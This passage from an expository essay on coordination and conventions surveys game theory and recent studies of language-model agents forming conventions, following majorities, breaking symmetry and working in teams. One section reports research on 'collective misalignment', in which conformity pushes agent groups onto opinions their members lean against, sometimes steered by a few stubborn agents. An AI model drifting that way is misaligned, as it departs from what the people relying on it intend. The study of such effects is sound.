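Lewis could meet this objection by still requiring that an alternative exist, but not that people know about it. This would change little in his account, because the expectations that sustain a convention concern only what people actually do. Not knowing the alternative causes problems only when people meet outsiders who follow a different convention. A driver who has never heard of driving on the left is dangerous in Britain because he won't see any need to ask which side people use.

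### Which convention lasts?

Lewis explains why a convention persists but doesn't predict which one a population will adopt. The economist Peyton Young addressed this question in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), using a model in which agents barely reason about each other.

In Young's model, people from a large population meet in pairs and play the same game over and over. Each player looks at a random sample of recent plays and chooses what would do best against it, but with a small probability ε makes a mistake and chooses at random. The sample has to be a small enough part of the recent record. Otherwise, two players who chose opposite sides of the road could both switch in response to the same events, and keep doing so forever. Random differences between samples break up such cycles, and if no one makes mistakes, the population eventually settles into a convention and stays there.

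If people sometimes make mistakes, no convention is permanent. A run of mistakes can fill enough people's samples of past choices to make the other choice look better, and the population switches to it. Conventions that take more mistakes to overturn therefore last longer.

In the earlier stag hunt, a hunter should hunt stag only if the partner is more than 2/3 likely to do so. Suppose hunters sample ten past plays. If everyone has been hunting stag, a hunter who sees four mistaken plays of hare will switch to hare, since only six of the ten plays are then stag. If everyone has been catching hares, a hunter must see seven mistaken plays of stag to switch. If each play has a one percent chance of being a mistake, four given plays are a million times as likely to all be mistakes as seven are. In the long run, the population will catch hares nearly all the time.

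Young proved that in two-player coordination games with two options each, as ε approaches zero, the population spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium. The global-games argument gives the same answer, but Young's agents need neither long chains of reasoning nor common knowledge. With more than two options, the model can select a different convention.

There are two reasons for caution. The long run can be very long, because at that error rate the chance that four particular plays are all mistakes is one in a hundred million. People also change conventions on purpose, as Sweden's government did in 1967 when it ordered traffic to move to the right side of the road.

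The model doesn't select between driving on the left and driving on the right. The payoffs are equal, so it takes as many mistakes to leave one convention as the other, and in the long run each prevails half the time. Which one a country has at a given moment depends on its history.

### Naming conventions among language models

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether groups of language models form conventions when all the options are equally good. In the main experiment, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs, and each chose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five interactions. Its prompt described a long game with a single partner and didn't mention the group or the changing partners.

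All four models tested, three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, formed conventions. At first, pairs rarely matched and several letters were in use. Then one letter became dominant, usually within about 15 rounds of the whole population. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement. The agents had to state their choice before giving any reason for it, so they didn't reach agreement by writing out arguments about what a partner would expect. Since they didn't know a population existed, the convention can't have been common knowledge among them, which supports Binmore.

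The agents roughly followed a simple form of precedent. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent that had just matched its first partner repeated its letter 99.4 percent of the time. After a mismatch, it switched to its partner's letter 97.3 percent of the time. If two agents kept playing each other and both always switched after a mismatch, they would never match after a first failure. Changing partners helps prevent this.

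If the letters are interchangeable, each should become the convention about half the time. The table shows the results for Q and M. The last two columns show how many agents had to use the rival letter at every turn to overturn an established convention. The counts come from the supplement by Ashery and colleagues.

| Model | First choices that were M | Runs that settled on M | Agents needed to replace M | Agents needed to replace Q |
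|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

None of the models had a statistically significant preference in its first choice, but all 80 runs with the two newer Llama models ended in M. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, and it comes from how the agents react to mixed evidence. A Llama 3.1 agent that had matched on Q and then met a partner using M switched to M 94 percent of the time, while an agent with the opposite history switched to Q 84 percent of the time. This small difference is enough to decide the outcome when it is repeated over many meetings. The evidence for Claude is weaker, because its runs split 26 to 14 and fair coin tosses would give a split at least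 that uneven about 8 percent of the time.

In Young's model, a convention is fragile if a few contrary observations are enough to make people switch, and whether a few are enough depends only on the payoffs. Here the payoffs were equal, but the letters affected how readily the agents switched. Llama 3.1 populations that started with everyone using Q moved to M on their own.

The share of the group needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 percent to a 67 percent majority. In a similar experiment with people, Damon Centola and colleagues found a tipping point of about 25 percent. The low figures for Llama 3 are hard to compare with the rest because those agents remembered only three interactions instead of five, so fewer contrary observations were enough to fill their memory.

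In a follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) showed that group size also matters. They recorded how four models responded to every possible memory and used those responses to simulate much larger groups. They tested eleven pairs of words. Interaction sometimes created a preference where agents had none, sometimes strengthened their initial preference, and sometimes reversed it. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

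In small groups, chance could decide which word won. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another. So Lewis's account of a lucky first success that everyone then copies fits small groups of these agents better than large ones.

The winning word also depended on the model. Given "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", although the agents' first choices were nearly the same in all four. Agents within each population learned to match each other, but an agent from a Qwen population would probably fail to match one from a GPT-4o population. Neither study tested this, because every population consisted of copies of one model.

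### Following the majority without a reason to agree

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2026), in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, studied larger groups in a simpler setting. The agents start evenly split between two arbitrary opinions, named by letters such as k and z. One agent at a time sees a list of the other agents' current opinions and, with no memory of earlier turns, states which opinion it wants to support. The researchers randomly swapped the letters as they went to cancel out any preference for one of them.

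They tested ten models released in 2023 and 2024. For all but GPT-3.5 Turbo, a single formula described the choices well. Let m be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion is then

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose 60 percent of the group hold the first opinion, so that m = 0.2. If β is 1, an agent picks that opinion about 60 percent of the time, and the majority doesn't grow. If β is 3, the figure is 77 percent, and the majority snowballs.

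Complete agreement is harder to reach, because even when everyone else agrees, an agent still picks the other opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time, which is less than one only if β is above ½ ln N. This threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most of the models, β also fell as the list got longer, so each of those models had a group size beyond which full agreement became very unlikely.

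In De Marzo and colleagues' simulations with 50 agents, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. The estimated limit on the size of a group that could reach agreement was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, though the researchers ran GPT-4 Turbo only once at that size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force, meaning how strongly its agents followed the majority, was still well above the threshold for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried.

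The researchers compare these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain roughly 150 to 200 relationships. The comparison is loose because maintaining a relationship is much harder than reading one line of a list.

More importantly, these agents had no coordination problem. Nobody told them to agree, rewarded them for agreeing or penalized them for disagreeing. They could see what the others did, so they didn't have to guess. The study therefore measures conformity. In Dolan's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026), De Marzo calls majority-following "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself". He expects that rewards would make agreement easier. That is plausible for a matching game, but in a divergence game, where agents succeed by choosing differently, following the majority would make them fail.

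Conformity can also keep a group on an option its members would not otherwise choose. In the same team's *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), agents in groups of 50 repeatedly chose between two opinions on real issues, on which the models did have leanings. Dolan reports that a group often settled for a long time on the opinion its members were inclined against, because that side happened to gain an early lead. A few agents that never changed their opinion could also push a group to that side, and the rest stayed there after the researchers removed those few.

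## Breaking symmetry among identical agents and unfamiliar partners

Two identical robots have to clean two rooms, and the job gets done only if they go to different rooms, which makes this a divergence game. If the robots run the same deterministic program and receive the same information, they will always go to the same room. Better reasoning about the partner doesn't help, because if one robot predicts that the other will take the larger room and heads for the smaller one, the other makes the same prediction and heads there too.

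In a matching game, the robots could both go to whichever room stands out, but here they need to choose different rooms, and a room that stands out would attract them both. They need some difference between themselves, like the one in Lewis's telephone example, where only one person had made the original call.

Without such a difference, the robots can still choose at random. If each picks uniformly among n options, they succeed with probability 1/n in a matching game, such as the meeting game, and (n − 1)/n in a divergence game. A robot that picks uniformly gets these odds whatever its partner does. Neither robot can guarantee itself better odds, because no choice improves on them if its partner picks uniformly.

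With many options, differing is easy. Two agents who each name a random letter of the alphabet will differ 96 percent of the time. It gets hard when there are as many agents as options. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, consider N agents that draw independently from the same distribution over K options. The chance that they all choose differently is at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

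If four robots choose independently among four rooms using the same probabilities, the chance that they all pick different rooms is at most about 9 percent. Agents that need to match face no such limit, because they always succeed if they all put probability 1 on the same option.

### Shared signals and repeated attempts

A random signal from outside can do better than separate coin tosses. In 1974, Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium, in which a device draws a joint plan at random, with probabilities that everyone knows, and shows each player only their own part. The plan is an equilibrium if no player, after seeing their part, expects to gain by doing something else while the others follow theirs. If a device tosses a coin to decide which robot goes left and which goes right, both rooms get cleaned every time. The robots must receive different signals, because they would react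 in the same way to a lamp that showed them both the same colour.

A traffic light creates what Aumann called a correlated equilibrium between two drivers who would each rather go first. Each goes first some of the time, and they never both go or both wait. Vanderschraaf (1995), in *Convention as correlated equilibrium*, uses this idea to widen Lewis's definition of convention. He defines a convention as a correlated equilibrium in which all agents want their intended actions to be common knowledge, and argues that many conventions are correlated equilibria but not Nash equilibria.

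Agents that meet repeatedly can coordinate without a device. Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller showed in 1990 how players with no common labels for their options can choose at random until they succeed, then use that success as a precedent. The two robots have an even chance of choosing different rooms in each round, so they have a 97 percent chance of doing so within five rounds. Once one has cleaned the left room and the other the right, they are no longer identical, and each can keep the room it cleaned.

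Even a failed attempt can help players coordinate. Suppose two players have to choose the same lever from three unlabelled ones, and they choose different levers in the first round. Neither has tried the third lever, so both can choose it in the second round.

All of this requires the agents' random choices to be independent. Two copies of a program that start their random number generators from the same seed will draw the same numbers and keep colliding.

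### Language models that have to differ

Copies of a language model are nearly identical agents, although they usually choose their words with some randomness. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested how well such copies match and how well they differ in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. The researchers gave 301 people in the United States and 16 language models 12 open-ended requests, such as naming a city or a colour, and queried each model 50 times per request.

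The first version of the task accepted any valid answer, the second rewarded an answer only if it matched a partner's, and the third rewarded an answer only if it differed. People could earn a $1 bonus, while the models were told in their prompts that they would "receive a reward" and that their partner was another language model. The table shows how often two answers agreed, the same measure as the coordination index. Agreement means success in the second version and failure in the third.

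| Pairs | Any answer | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 3.5% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

People and models both responded to the rewards, but copies of the same model already agreed more than half the time when they had no reason to. This made matching easier and differing harder. Pairs of different models are the fairer comparison with people, since two people aren't copies of each other either, and these pairs still collided more than twice as often as people did.

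The models varied a lot. Gemma 3 27B's answers matched 92 percent of the time in the first two versions and 93 percent when differing was rewarded, so the instruction to differ had practically no effect. DeepSeek-R1's matches fell to 11 percent. When trying to differ, OpenAI's o4-mini gave about 24 different answers per request, compared with about 20 from an equally large sample of people. Its answers still matched 14 percent of the time, so it must have given a few of them much more often than the rest. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

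When the models were rewarded for giving different answers, their written reasoning was mostly about choosing something obscure. This makes sense if the partner gives the obvious answer. But a copy of the same model will reject an obvious answer like Paris for the same reason, and may well choose the same obscure town.

Telling the models to list many valid answers and choose one at random reduced collisions. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, also reduced collisions, but it lowered agreement in all three versions and so made matching worse. Lowering the temperature had the opposite effects. Even at the most extreme settings, people were still better than the models at differing and worse at matching. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy, or a person, changed what it wrote about the partner but had little effect on the results.

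### Did the players have numbers?

In a second experiment, two newer models did much better at choosing differently from their partners, but they may have had a cue. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had thirteen models play copies of themselves in two-player games with two to ten options. The models played each game once, without communicating, and knew that their partner was the same model. They answered by giving a probability for each option.

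The score compares the pair's joint payoff a with three benchmarks. N is the payoff in the worst equilibrium where both players use the same strategy, O is the best joint payoff in the table, and W is the worst. If a is at least N, the score is (a − N)/(O − N). Otherwise it is (a − N)/(N − W). A score of 1 means the pair got the best possible joint payoff, 0 means it did as well as that equilibrium, and −1 means it got the worst possible joint payoff.

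A simple divergence game gives 1 point for choosing different options and none for matching. A score of −0.5 means that a pair succeeds half as often as it would by choosing at random. With two options, random choice succeeds 50 percent of the time, so that pair succeeds 25 percent of the time. With ten options, random choice succeeds 90 percent of the time, so the same score means succeeding 45 percent of the time.

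Several open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B, scored above 0 in the matching games but below −0.5 in the divergence games, where they would have done better by choosing every option with equal probability. The two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did far better, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

Two agents with nothing to tell them apart shouldn't be able to score that high. If both draw their choices from the same distribution and every way of differing scores the same, their best average score is 0, which they get by choosing uniformly. Something must have distinguished the copies, most likely a player number. Sinishaw and colleagues write that they queried the two copies "as Players 1 and 2", but they also attribute the weaker models' failures to the lack of a player index.

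If the prompts did include the player numbers, or if each copy could see which payoffs in the table were its own, the copies could solve the game with the rule "Player 1 takes the first option and Player 2 takes the second." The frontier models' scores would then show that they can use such a cue, but not that identical agents can choose differently without one.

Giving identical agents different labels helps them coordinate only if they also agree on what each label means they should do. In one of Yuan and colleagues' tests, two copies of a model had ten steps to collect eight balls, and got a ball only when exactly one of them reached for it. At temperature 0 they never collected all eight, even when the prompt named one of them Leader and the other Follower. The word "Leader" doesn't determine which ball to take, so both copies reached for the same ball, revised their choice in the same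 way and collided again.

Asking each agent to predict its partner's choice helped somewhat, but the predictions were right only about 30 percent of the time when the agents had to choose different balls, compared with over 90 percent when they had to choose the same one. A different prompt told each agent to work out a division of the whole task and then take the part that went with its role. The benchmark included tasks that required matching choices and tasks that required different ones. Across all of them, the success rate was 99.6 percent with this prompt, up from 71.1 percent with prediction.

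### Partners from separate training runs

Copies of one model share their habits, but agents that learned separately may not, even if their designers used the same method. Researchers often train cooperative agents by self-play, in which an agent improves by playing with copies of itself. The copies can settle on any convention that works between them, and a partner from another training run may have settled on a different one. Cross-play pairs agents from different training runs to test for zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating with a separately trained partner at the first meeting.

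*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Matching on any of nine levers scores 1, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9. The players have no shared names or positions for the levers, so they can't coordinate by both choosing, for example, the one on the far left.

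Self-play settles at random on one of the nine levers that pay 1. An agent trained this way always scores 1 with a copy of itself, but it matches a separately trained partner only about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Both agents would do better by choosing the 0.9 lever, the only one they can single out. Team reasoning likewise leads players to choose the 9 in the earlier game with two 10s and a 9.

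Hu and colleagues' training method, other-play, finds this answer by changing what the agent tries to maximise. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average score when one player follows policy π₁ and the other follows π₂, where a policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest J. Other-play instead maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where φ is a relabelling of the game that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged, and E is the average over all such relabellings, each equally likely.

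In the lever game, the relabellings shuffle the nine levers that pay 1. If the policy is "pull lever 3", the relabelled partner pulls lever 3 only one time in nine, so the policy earns 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever always keeps its label because no other lever pays the same, so a policy of pulling it earns 0.9. The training program gives each agent its own random relabelling in every game, so the agents can't learn to rely on arbitrary labels.

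The main test in 2020 was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colour and number so that they can play cards in the right order, and the maximum score is 25. Self-play agents invent private codes. For example, one agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Swapping the five colours leaves the game unchanged, so Hu and colleagues used those swaps as the relabellings.

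| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with an extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play barely lowered scores within a pair and greatly raised them across pairs. The extra task, in which the agent also learned to predict whether its own cards were safe to play or discard, helped slightly more than other-play when each was used alone, and using both worked best. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

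### When other-play leaves a tie

Other-play removes arbitrary choices between labels but can leave other arbitrary choices in place. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found an example with only two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players gain 1 if they choose the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other chose.

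The players can only guess in the first round. If they match, they can match again either by both repeating their choice or by both switching to the other lever. If they miss, they guess again. Either plan scores ½ on average, and both are optimal under other-play. But if one player repeats and the other switches, every match in the first round is followed by a miss in the second, and the average falls to −½. When Treutlein and colleagues trained agents on this game, agents from different runs learned different plans.

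Most people would probably repeat what had just worked, but the other-play objective does not favour doing so. This may also explain part of the gap of more than 8 points in Hanabi between other-play agents' scores with their own partners and with others.

Treutlein and colleagues' remedy is a tie-breaker. Each designer trains several policies and keeps the one that scores highest on an agreed formula, which in their work was a neural network with random weights. They proved that other-play with a suitable tie-breaker is optimal when designers can share an algorithm but no labels. They weren't satisfied with this remedy, because designers who can agree on an arbitrary formula have already coordinated. They proposed letting designers share general ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds, though the line between a general idea and an implementation detail is hard to draw exactly.

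Other-play also needs someone to supply the relabellings. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) let the agents learn them. Their method trains several good policies by self-play, then searches for remappings of observations and actions that turn these policies into others that score just as well. These remappings don't have to preserve the game's rules, so the method can find equivalences that a simple swap of colours would miss. The agents then train by other-play using the remappings.

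In Hanabi, agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 4.02 points with separately trained partners. Other-play with all 120 colour swaps raised this to 8.61, and other-play with only 11 learned remappings raised it to 21.64. Hu and colleagues' best agents scored slightly more, but they were given the colour swaps and an extra task designed for Hanabi.

The method was less successful in a version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The average score with separately trained partners rose from 6.74 to 15.8, while the score with training partners fell from about 162 to 28. The method fails in the two-lever game because no remapping of observations and actions turns "repeat" into "switch". It works with three levers and two rounds, since players who choose different levers in the first round can both move to the one neither has tried.

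### Assigned roles

When designers control all the agents, the simplest remedy is to give them different roles. Agents seldom develop a lasting leader by themselves. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) covers 707 runs in which copies of a Qwen model worked together through a shared forum without assigned roles. In 149 of the runs, the agents addressed at least eight instructions to named teammates, but one agent gave most of the instructions throughout in only five of those runs.

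In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested the effect of giving a team of agents a leader. Each agent served a different user with their own goals, so this was not a pure coordination game. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent submit jobs to a shared computing budget that was too small to run all the jobs. The score was the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible total.

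Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other reached 30 percent, compared with 64 percent for a single agent that served everyone. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 12 and 32 percent. Many agents in the larger teams never did anything. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen.

Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size, even when the leader could only give advice. An adviser cannot enforce a plan, so it may have helped as Aumann's device does, by picking out one plan for everyone to follow. But the leaders were also told to get the most value out of the budget, unlike the other agents. When leaders were told to rank the jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent, but teams of sixteen did not.

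In a related setting, agents had to merge code changes before a deadline. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader as with one if they all knew the order of priority, because each agent could use the shared ranking to work out whose turn it was.

Roles can also leave some work unassigned. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of teams of coding agents, included a task with eight linked steps. Teams of two and four succeeded in nine out of ten runs. Teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten because two of the steps had to fit together and no agent was responsible for both.

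Having a leader made little difference in Paliskara and colleagues' study of agents placing group orders and bookings, where one user had made a special request. The researchers reran cases in which the team had ignored the request. Opus 5 teams honoured it 47 percent of the time when only a leader could check out, and 46 percent when nothing was changed. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73 percent. The teams already had an agent to place the order, but it often did so before reading what the others wanted.
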